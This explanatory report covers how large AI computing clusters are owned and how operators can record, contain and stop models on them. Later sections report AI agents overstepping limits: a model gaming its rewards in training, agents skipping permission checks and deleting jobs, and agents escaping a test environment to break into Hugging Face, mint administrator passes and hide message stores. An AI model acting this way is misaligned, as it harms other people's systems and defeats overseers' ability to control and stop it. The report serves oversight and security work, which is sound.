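# Stopping and overseeing AI models that run on very large company-controlled computing clusters

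## What a very large AI cluster is and who controls it

A very large AI cluster is a group of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, connected by a fast network, that a company manages as one machine. Companies use these clusters to build AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, and to run the finished models for the public and their own staff. The largest sites can draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a mid-sized city. A few firms own most of this capacity, and often they did not make the models that run on it. Anyone who wants to limit or stop a model therefore has to know how the parts of the system fit together and which company controls each one.

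### From one chip to a site

A very large AI cluster is built from accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models very fast. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Several accelerators share a server with ordinary processors, a cabinet of servers is a rack, and a cluster is many racks on one fast network. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, a post from a research consultancy, describes a small cluster with 384 accelerators and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks, linked by 6,912 optical modules so that any chip can reach any other directly. The clusters this report covers are hundreds of times larger.

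A site is the buildings, power supply and cooling at one location. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, counts buildings as one site if they lie within roughly 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings need not share a network, so one site can hold several clusters. An example is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (the AI business of SpaceX, formerly xAI). According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI brought a cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips online there by October 2025, a second of the same size by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more chips by June. A company can also link several sites into one cluster, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below the largest scale.

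### What runs on the chips

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, the cluster runs the model on huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights over weeks or months to improve the model's outputs. The cluster also saves checkpoints, which are versions of the weights from particular moments. Anyone with the weights and enough accelerators can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original in place.

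Running a trained model is called inference. An operator loads the model's weights into the memory of a group of accelerators, and this running copy then answers requests or works as an agent on a longer task. The number of copies a site can hold depends on how many chips each one needs. If each copy needed a rack of 72 accelerators, the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in mid-2026 could hold about 6,100 copies. If each copy needed only eight chips, the site could hold 55,000. These figures are illustrations, since no site gives all its chips to one model, but they put the order of magnitude at thousands or tens of thousands of copies, each of which can serve many people at once.

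Software called the control plane starts the copies, decides which jobs run on which machines, and restarts jobs that fail. According to Forrester, the ordinary processors in the Huawei system handle this scheduling and fault recovery. Automatic restarts can make a model harder to stop. If the control plane cannot distinguish a copy that someone has killed from one that has crashed, it will restart the copy unless someone has also changed the control plane's instructions.

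"Deployed" ordinarily means that a company offers a model to customers, through an app or through a programming interface (an API) that other firms build on. Here it also covers models that a developer provides only to its own researchers and engineers, because these have weights and running copies like any other model and occupy the same kind of accelerators. A large part of a developer's computing doesn't serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between inference for its users and research and development. The research half covers training and experiments, so its size is weak evidence of how heavily staff use unreleased models. But an outsider who watches only the public products sees about half of what the machines are doing.

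### How large the largest sites are

The size of a cluster is commonly measured by its IT power or its computing capacity. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone; cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. Computing capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit is based on chip specifications, it doesn't show how real performance varies with the job.

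By late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first in both power and computing capacity, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The site that Amazon built for the developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was second by power with 1,037 MW, ahead of the Oracle site that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Abilene has more computing capacity, with 1.019 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. The power figures are for capacity, and average power consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that.

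Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, conflicts with the ranking given here because it puts New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. The New Carlisle figure is the same in both rankings, but the estimate for Colossus 2 changed from 946 MW, the level for June 2026, to a later 1,246 MW. Colossus 2 had more computing capacity on either estimate. The order by power is less certain, since the two sites differ by less than the usual error in such estimates.

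Since August 2024, when the first Colossus site opened, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to ten record-holding observations. The rate is uncertain because the observations are few and noisy. When the analysts varied the data at random within its likely errors, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and most of the gap presumably comes from chips that do more computation per watt. Growth will likely pause next, as Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Much larger sites are under construction for after that, including Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should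 reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

### From public laboratories to a few companies

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 accelerators and a power requirement of about 13 MW. By March 2025 it was the first Colossus, with 200,000 accelerators and a requirement of about 300 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers some 500 systems, found that the private share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, but this weakness is less serious because the shift is so large. The true shift may be even larger, because public bodies tend to announce their machines and companies often do not, so the dataset probably underrepresents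 private systems.

Companies now own the leading machines largely because they spend more. The hardware for the first Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government systems cost about $600 million each. Governments that could once ask their own staff what was running on the leading machine now have to ask a company. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data even on how much AI computing their own country has. They suggest that governments could require companies to report the size of their largest systems and of their total infrastructure.

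Ownership within the private sector is increasingly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

### Developer, host and customer

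Owning the chips is not the same as deciding what they do. Three roles are involved. The developer trained the model and decides how to offer it. The host owns or operates the site where the model runs. The customer uses the model, whether that is a person with a chatbot or a business that has built a product on it. (A developer that rents chips is also paying the host, but "customer" here always means someone who uses the model.)

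Sometimes one company is both the developer and the host. When Google runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs in its own buildings, the same chief executive oversees both roles. At the first Colossus site, now called Colossus 1, the developer and the host are separate firms and in some respects rivals. SpaceXAI owns the chips, and Anthropic uses all of the capacity under a May 2026 agreement, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. In August 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor as the three users of Colossus 2.

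The table covers the five developers that Epoch AI follows most closely. The amounts are median estimates for December 2025, with 90% ranges in brackets, but the arrangements include deals from 2026.

| Developer | Computing in use (million H100-equivalents) | Owns or rents | Main hosts | Example of a large site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Owns, through its parent | Google | Pryor |
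| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly owns, rents some | Meta; also Google and CoreWeave | Prometheus |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Owns, and rents capacity to others | SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Abilene (Oracle) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents | Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave | New Carlisle (Amazon) |

The split is less clear than it looks in the table. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory share their parents' chips with other work, such as choosing advertisements, and probably use only about half of the total. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and now rents capacity from SpaceX. There can also be more than one host. For example, Microsoft obtains some of its computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own clients.

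Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their own APIs. These copies of the models run on the cloud company's machines, and the cloud company deals with the customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may lack operational control over this computing. Such copies took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing in 2025, and Microsoft's service for OpenAI models may have needed up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. A developer that shuts down every copy it manages directly could therefore leave a substantial number running.

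There is also a great deal of computing that none of the five developers uses. Their medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating total at about 16 million at the end of 2025, assuming that new chips take one quarter to install, which leaves the five with well under half. If installation takes two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to around half. The price of an hour of GPU time had risen by about 30% in 2026 by May, when that estimate was made, which indicates that little of the remaining computing is idle. But a single running copy of a model needs few chips relative to this market, so a tight supply would make it expensive to run thousands of copies elsewhere but would do little to prevent someone from running a handful.

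### What scale changes for oversight

Five companies own most of the capacity, so a government can cover most of it by dealing with very few firms. A single site may run thousands of copies of a model, and all of them have to end before the model has stopped there. Several models, sometimes from competing developers, can share one site, so shutting down the whole site also stops models that nobody meant to stop. Stopping a model at one site does not prevent anyone who holds its weights from running it elsewhere. Shutting down a site is also expensive. Epoch AI estimated the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August 2026, which comes to about $20 million for each day the site stands idle, assuming a working life of five years.

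## Recording where model copies are and who can reach them

To stop one model without shutting down the rest of a site, an operator needs two records. The model record lists every checkpoint, running copy and derivative model (one made by training the original further or by training on its outputs), and every site that holds them, including partners' cloud platforms. The access record lists every person, service and AI agent that can read the weights or send commands to the control plane. Operators have to keep both records current because there may be no time to reconstruct them in an emergency.

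### The model record

Product names are a poor basis for this record because two products can be the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that company document by the security blog rud.is. Fable 5 has broader filters against dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. If Anthropic shut down every copy named Fable 5, the same weights would still be running as Mythos 5.

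The record needs an identifier for the weights themselves. A common choice is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. Identical files give the same hash, and any change to a file gives a different one. This test is too strict for some purposes, because saving the weights at lower numerical precision produces an entirely new hash even though the model behaves almost as before. Each entry should therefore also name the weights from which the copy's weights were derived. An operator who finds a fault in one checkpoint can then trace all the weights derived from it, which may share the fault.

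Some of the most important entries are for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. If any saved versions from those three days survive, the record should mark them as not to be run. For a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed training environments to see what habits it would pick up. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was made for research, but anyone with access to its weights could load it, as with any other derivative model. The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also counts two internal models in the company's August report, one of them somewhat more capable than Mythos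 5. A list of models by release date, such as the one in an appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, has no natural place for an unreleased checkpoint.

Running copies come and go far faster than files, so nobody can list them by hand. Whenever the control plane starts a copy, it has to record the hash of the weights, the machines, the account that requested the copy and the purpose. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND (2024), distinguishes five settings that an operator can check for gaps in these records: training, research, internal use, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently. Copies outside the developer's own systems are the hardest to track, because another company's control plane holds the information. For each partner platform, the developer needs to know at least which weights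 are there, who at the partner can end the copies, and how the partner will confirm that they have ended.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for developers. According to the security association ASIS International, these include a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store a model's parameters, and measures to prevent copying to devices the developer does not manage. The research centre CSET explains that the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A storage registry is a good start, but whoever carries out a stop also needs to know which jobs are using the parameters and who can restart them.

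It isn't clear that any developer has a complete model record. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development, so it evidently did not think it had them yet.

### How little of a cluster a model needs

The record has to be nearly complete because even a small unrecorded part of a cluster could hold many copies of a model. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights) and each takes one byte, so the weights need about 1 TB. A machine with eight accelerators of 192 GB each has 1,536 GB of accelerator memory, which fits one copy and leaves roughly 500 GB for the requests being processed. A cluster of 200,000 such accelerators has 25,000 machines and could hold about 25,000 copies. If the record missed just 0.1% of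 the cluster, or 200 accelerators, that part could hold 25 copies.

The number of copies the cluster can hold depends on the precision of the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a copy needs 2 TB and no longer fits on one machine; with two machines per copy, the cluster could hold 12,500. At half a byte per parameter, a copy would fit on four accelerators and the cluster could hold 50,000. A stop that succeeds on 99.9% of the cluster can still leave dozens of copies running.

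Nobody would notice those copies from the site's total power use or workload, because ordinary changes in demand are likely to be much larger than 0.1%. The operator has to find the remaining copies job by job. It helps to check first that each copy listed in the record has ended, and then to check what each of the 25,000 machines is running. Any machine whose work matches no entry in the record needs an explanation.

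That second check depends on being able to tell which weights a machine is using, since a job's label can be wrong. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The signatures have so far exposed one very rare and harmless integrity fault. This result is encouraging, but the system is still a prototype under the developer's own control, so it does not settle how an outside auditor could check the same records.

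### The access record

The access record should show separately whether each account can read the model's weights and whether it can command the control plane. Someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them to a place that a shutdown would not reach. Control-plane access lets a person start or end copies of the model, or change the instructions for restarting them, without opening the weights file.

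Besides the developer's employees, the record includes the host's technicians, contractors and outside evaluators, who may all have some form of access. Evaluators are a weak point, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, which summarises work by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI found no common framework for granting or revoking evaluators' access and no standard way to manage their credentials. It considered permission to change a model's internals especially dangerous, because an intruder could use it to corrupt the model's behaviour without setting off an alarm.

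Services are programs with their own accounts, such as the software that loads weights onto new machines or makes backups. Their permissions often stay active around the clock, and people forget about them. An agent often works through the account of the employee who started it. If the log records only the employee's name, nobody can later separate what the person did from what the agent did. Each agent, including any started by another agent, needs its own identity and an entry naming the person responsible for it.

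The record should also include indirect access, because an engineer who can edit the list of permissions, or the code of a service that reads the weights, can in effect read the weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND proposes giving most staff a restricted software interface that lets them use the model but not copy the weights. That seems right for most research, which requires running the model more often than reading the weights directly. However, the people who maintain the interface would still be on the list of those with access.

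### Controls on the accounts

An account with a standing permission holds it all the time. A temporary permission is requested for a particular task and expires soon afterwards. Replacing standing permissions with temporary ones makes a stolen password less useful and leaves fewer accounts to suspend in an emergency. In its post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The company's August risk report also lists hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, according to rud.is.

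Requiring approval from two people protects against a single dishonest or deceived employee. Anthropic already required this for access to weights in May 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for a non-profit task force with advisers from several AI companies, also requires at least one of the two to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Under the draft, technical means such as splitting a secret key between the two can ensure that neither acts alone.

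The same two-person rule could be harmful if it applied to stopping a model. The US government guidance that the draft builds on advises organisations to consider the risks of dual approval when safety requires an immediate response. It would be sensible to require two people's approval for reading, exporting or restarting a model, but only one person's for stopping it. One person could then stop a model by mistake, which would disrupt customers and unfinished work. But the company can reverse that mistake by restarting the model, while it cannot take back weights that have left its systems.

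Two network rules limit what an intruder can do with an account. The first blocks outbound traffic by default, so a cluster's machines can connect only to outside destinations that someone has approved. The second requires services to verify each other, so even a program on the internal network has to prove its identity before another will accept its request. Anthropic said in the same August post that it had adopted both. Both rules also improve the records, because each approved destination is a known way out and each request to load weights comes from a named account. Thiergart and colleagues would also require an accelerator chip to prove its identity and configuration before it received any sensitive data.

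These rules can also lock out staff who need to stop a model, for example if the login system fails or an attacker takes it over. Companies commonly prepare for this by creating emergency accounts, keeping the credentials offline, and setting an alarm to go off whenever an account is used. Such accounts are in tension with RAND's strictest level, which rules out any alternative route to the keys that protect the weights. Letting the accounts end running copies and block new ones, but not read the weights, mostly resolves this.

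The stop command should not depend on the systems it is meant to stop. If it passes through the cluster's control plane, a fault there can block it, and so can an attacker or an agent with enough permissions. A more robust design sends the command from a machine outside the cluster, with its own credentials and network connection. That machine also keeps a recent copy of the model record, so that operators who lose contact with the cluster can still look up what was running on it. Staff need to rehearse using this route, because otherwise it may stop working without anyone noticing.

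### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Most of Anthropic's changes came before the summer incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In early April the security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences because it judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Besides the account and network changes, the company retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services, tightened the isolated environments in which workloads run, and expanded monitoring of individual machines. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

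After the incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This comes from the company's own post, which gives no figures for how many accounts lost access or how many still have it. The post is good evidence of what a large developer thought it had to fix, but less so of how well the fixes work.

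### Slowing the theft of weights

A large file of model weights takes a long time to copy over a slow connection. A 1 TB file has 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) at 10 Gbit/s and 800,000 seconds (about nine days) at 10 Mbit/s. Staff probably couldn't notice the copying, investigate and respond within 13 minutes, but they would have a reasonable chance of doing so within nine days.

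In May 2025, Anthropic described preliminary limits on how fast data can leave its systems, combined with systems that can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish copying a model before being detected, even after breaking into much of the system. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, information also needed for the model record.

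Such limits are harder to set for a large cluster because the combined legitimate output of its copies is large. Suppose each of the 25,000 copies writes 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, at four bytes per token. Their total output is 100 MB a second, or 800 Mbit/s. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let 1 TB out in under three hours, if a thief could use all of it. A machine running one copy sends only 32 kbit/s, so sending 1 TB at that rate would take almost eight years. A limit on each machine, or on a small group of machines, is therefore far stronger than one limit around the whole site. It is weaker against a thief who controls many machines and can divide the file among them.

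Thiergart and colleagues recommend that hardware enforce the output limit, so that it holds even when other defences fail, and that the operator set it according to the model's size. They say this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the operator needs other controls or has to send out less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some called them extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different systems, since a cluster for internal research can tolerate a much tighter limit than one that serves millions of customers.

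Bandwidth limits give less protection to smaller derivative models. A model with 10 billion parameters at one byte each is 10 GB, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at 10 Mbit/s. The limits also don't stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of the first. Anthropic's working definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, according to rud.is, and transcripts leave through the same channel as any other answer. The resulting model would not appear in the developer's record.

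### RAND's security levels

How much of this is enough depends on who might try to take the weights. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the table lists those most relevant to copies and access.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
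| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies across the company's network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Centralised, restricted storage; approval by several people; interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; encryption of weights even during use, where available |
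| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; no alternative route to the keys |

RAND requires monitoring of copies from SL2 onward because it considers keeping weights in a few monitored places a prerequisite for many other forms of control. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The access record is meant to catch misuse by an employee or a compromised account, so SL3 is the lowest level that fits the arrangements described here.

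RAND's levels date from 2024. A revision in June of that year extended the report's appendix on methods of attack but did not change the levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, has a separate set of five levels for the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to contain than weights because a person can pass some of it on in a short conversation. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes the name SL5 from RAND and fills in requirements that companies would have to plan years ahead, but it is not a RAND revision.

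Under that draft, developers would keep their most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks each in a single building with no network connection to the others. Any transfer above the outbound limit would travel on encrypted physical media. This would make the model record much easier to keep, since each enclave has one address and someone would have to physically carry a large model out of the building to move it. It would also make training across several sites difficult or impossible, as the draft acknowledges.

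RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, especially for a model that serves the public. Its experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is roughly consistent with this. According to rud.is, the company designed its protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states using novel attacks are out of scope, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet withstand those. The report lists ten controls on model weights, including two-party approval and limits on outgoing bandwidth,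 but the public version omits caveats on six of them.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under very strict security and planned to run some inference in isolated environments in the near future.

### How the records fail

Forgotten checkpoints make it harder to stop a model and to secure its weights. RAND notes that a thief can steal a model from an extra, less secure copy even if the main system is well protected. Such copies accumulate through ordinary work. A researcher saves a version for an experiment and changes teams, a backup outlives the original, or a partner keeps an old version to avoid disrupting a customer. OpenAI found a checkpoint late in July 2026. The most useful precaution is probably to give every entry in the record an expiry date. Someone then has to justify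 keeping the checkpoint, or it is deleted or moved to restricted storage.

When several people use one credential, a log can show that the credential was active but not who was using it. This problem can extend to outside firms. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a platform flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was within reach for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic heard of the problem from an outside tip. The company contained it within 90 minutes, so almost all of the delay was in finding out about it. The contractors did not obtain any weights.

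A control and its log can also fail together. According to rud.is, Anthropic ran its human-feedback vendors' traffic for about eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biological content. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have caught, so nothing alerted reviewers. The system that records an action should therefore be separate from the system that permits it, with different people able to change each.

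Agents with administrators' rights combine several of these problems. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's AI use or covering it with automated monitoring. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered what had happened. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

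The agents in this case damaged other people's work, but the same kind of access rights can matter during a stop. An agent that can delete jobs on a cluster may also be able to start them or change which jobs the control plane restarts. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the time of the report, its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, and it sampled as little as 0.02% of some kinds of internal traffic. Anthropic later expanded the monitoring, which should have narrowed that gap. Sampling can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour over many tasks, but it will usually miss a single deletion or new copy, so the control plane has to record every deletion and every new copy, along with the account responsible.

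## Choosing how much to stop, from one account to a whole model

Once an operator knows where a model's copies are and who can reach them, it must decide how much to stop. If one customer is misusing a model, suspending that account may be enough. If a model attacks other systems while its developer is testing it, the developer may have to shut down every copy, including those inside the company. Several measures lie between these two, and confusing them is dangerous because a developer can cut off every customer while thousands of copies keep working for its own staff.

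### Deployment corrections

The idea of a graded response to a model that proves dangerous after release goes back to *Deployment corrections*, which O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where firms prepare for break-ins with written plans, constant monitoring and staff who know in advance which decisions are theirs. Their measures fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, removal of capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The developer chooses measures to suit the threat. For example, it could filter the answers of a model that can describe a dangerous pathogen, or cap output to slow someone who is mass-producing misinformation.

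Developers have since adopted parts of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting deployment among the elements they share. Those conditions mostly concern holding back a model whose safeguards aren't ready, which is easier than withdrawing one that people already depend on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI reported formal incident plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Legislators have also put graduated measures into a US bill.

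O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models that customers reach through an API. They excluded models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't enforce restrictions on those. Their "shutdown" group covers everything from withdrawing a product to destroying the model. On a large cluster these are separate jobs, often done by different people, and a developer can finish one without starting the next. The table below therefore splits shutdown into several measures.

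### The measures in rising order

All eight measures work through software and leave the site running. An operator can combine them, or start with a narrow one and widen it as evidence comes in.

| Measure | Who acts | What ends | What continues | Who else it affects | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or pattern of use | Developer's security team, or the cloud company that serves the customer | Requests from that account, or of that kind | All other use | Colleagues on the same account; people whose honest work looks similar | Test requests fail; the activity doesn't reappear under new accounts |
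| Throttle | Whoever runs the API | Use above the limit | Use below it, harmful or not | Heavy users and long agent tasks | Measured use stays under the limit, per customer and in total |
| Disable a capability | Developer | One function, such as web access or further training by customers | The rest of the model | Products built on that function | Calls to the function fail; testers cannot get round the block |
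| Move users to an older model | Developer and partner platforms | Customer requests to the newer model | The older model; internal use of the newer one | Products that the older model cannot support | Logs show no customer requests reaching the newer model |
| Access cut | Developer and partner platforms | All use by customers | Internal use; copies already loaded | Every customer, including essential services | Test requests fail on every outside route |
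| Inference stop | Developer's infrastructure staff, plus partners for the copies they manage | Every running copy, including internal ones | Stored weights; training; derivative models | Staff and agents in the middle of a task | Every recorded copy has ended, no machine has the weights loaded, and nothing restarts |
| Stop derivative models | Developer, and any customer or partner running one | Copies and training of models made from the original | Unrelated models; derivatives missing from the record | Customers with their own adapted versions | The same checks for every model descended from the original |
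| Weight lockdown | Security staff and whoever runs the storage | The ability to start a new copy | Copies already in memory; stolen copies | Researchers and investigators | Attempts to load the weights fail; no file remains in the old locations |

The narrow measures are quick to apply but leave gaps. If a developer limits each account to 100 prompts an hour, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can still send 100,000, so the developer also needs a limit for each verified customer or for the model as a whole. An allowlist keeps access for chosen customers and removes it for everyone else, which is useful when the developer can't tell who the attackers are.

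Removing a model's access to a tool is more reliable than training the model not to use a capability it has. If the software around a model no longer connects it to the web, the model can't use that connection, whatever it outputs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training from human feedback steers a model away from showing a dangerous capability but doesn't delete it. A user with a clever enough prompt may still bring it out.

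Moving everyone to an older model keeps most services going, but the older model may have the same fault. In one of the invented cases in *Deployment corrections*, a model hijacks requests meant for its other copies to gain computing power. The developer shuts it down and tests earlier models for the same behaviour before bringing any of them back. Such testing would be sensible in a real case too, at least for faults that arise in training, because successive models often share much of their training data and methods.

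An access cut can come suddenly and affect more users than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and complying with it meant disabling both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in its advice to clients that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic announced the suspension of access but did not commit to shutting down the running copies, which is a further step with its own procedure.

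### How an inference stop works

An inference stop has five parts, listed below in the order that suits a planned stop. If an agent is attacking something, revoking its credentials should come first, or at the same time as the rest.

1. Remove the model from request routing. Software at the front of the service passes each request to a running copy. The operator deletes the model from its list of destinations, so that new requests fail or go to a different model. The same has to happen on the internal routes, such as staff tools and queues of overnight work, and on partners' platforms.

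2. Change the control plane's target. The control plane restarts ended copies because it keeps comparing the number running with a stored target. If the target is 5,000 and someone ends 1,000 copies, it starts 1,000 more. The operator sets the target to zero and switches off anything that could raise it again, such as a program that adds copies when demand rises. Blocking access to the stored weights at this point adds a second barrier, because a machine that tries to restart a copy will usually have nothing to load.

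3. End the copies. The operator can let each copy finish its current work or kill it at once. An answer in a chatbot takes seconds or minutes, so waiting costs little, but an agent's task can run for hours. A copy under suspicion should end immediately, after staff have saved its logs if they can do so without delay.

4. Revoke the agents' credentials. An agent is usually a separate program that sends requests to a model and acts on the answers, using its own passwords and keys. The program can outlive the model. If its settings name a second model as a backup, it may carry on with the same task using that one.

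5. Deal with actions already under way in outside systems. An agent may have left a payment half made, a job scheduled for the next day or a rented server running. Someone has to go through the log of its actions and cancel or reverse what they can, often with help from the owners of those systems.

The fourth and fifth parts are easy to underestimate. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 5 July, some days before the break-in, OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken over an internal server for software packages. It took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material for a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator's pass. Cancelling existing passes wouldn't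 have prevented this, so the operator also has to replace the key that signs them.

Shutting down every copy of the model would not have removed the other things these agents left behind. They had stored stolen credentials and attack code in an outsider's account on another company's service, and had created connections that might have exposed internal systems to the internet. They had also replaced a trusted software image with one they controlled, so that a later job fetching the image would have run their code, although OpenAI found no evidence that any job did. On 20 July alone, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had been using to exchange messages.

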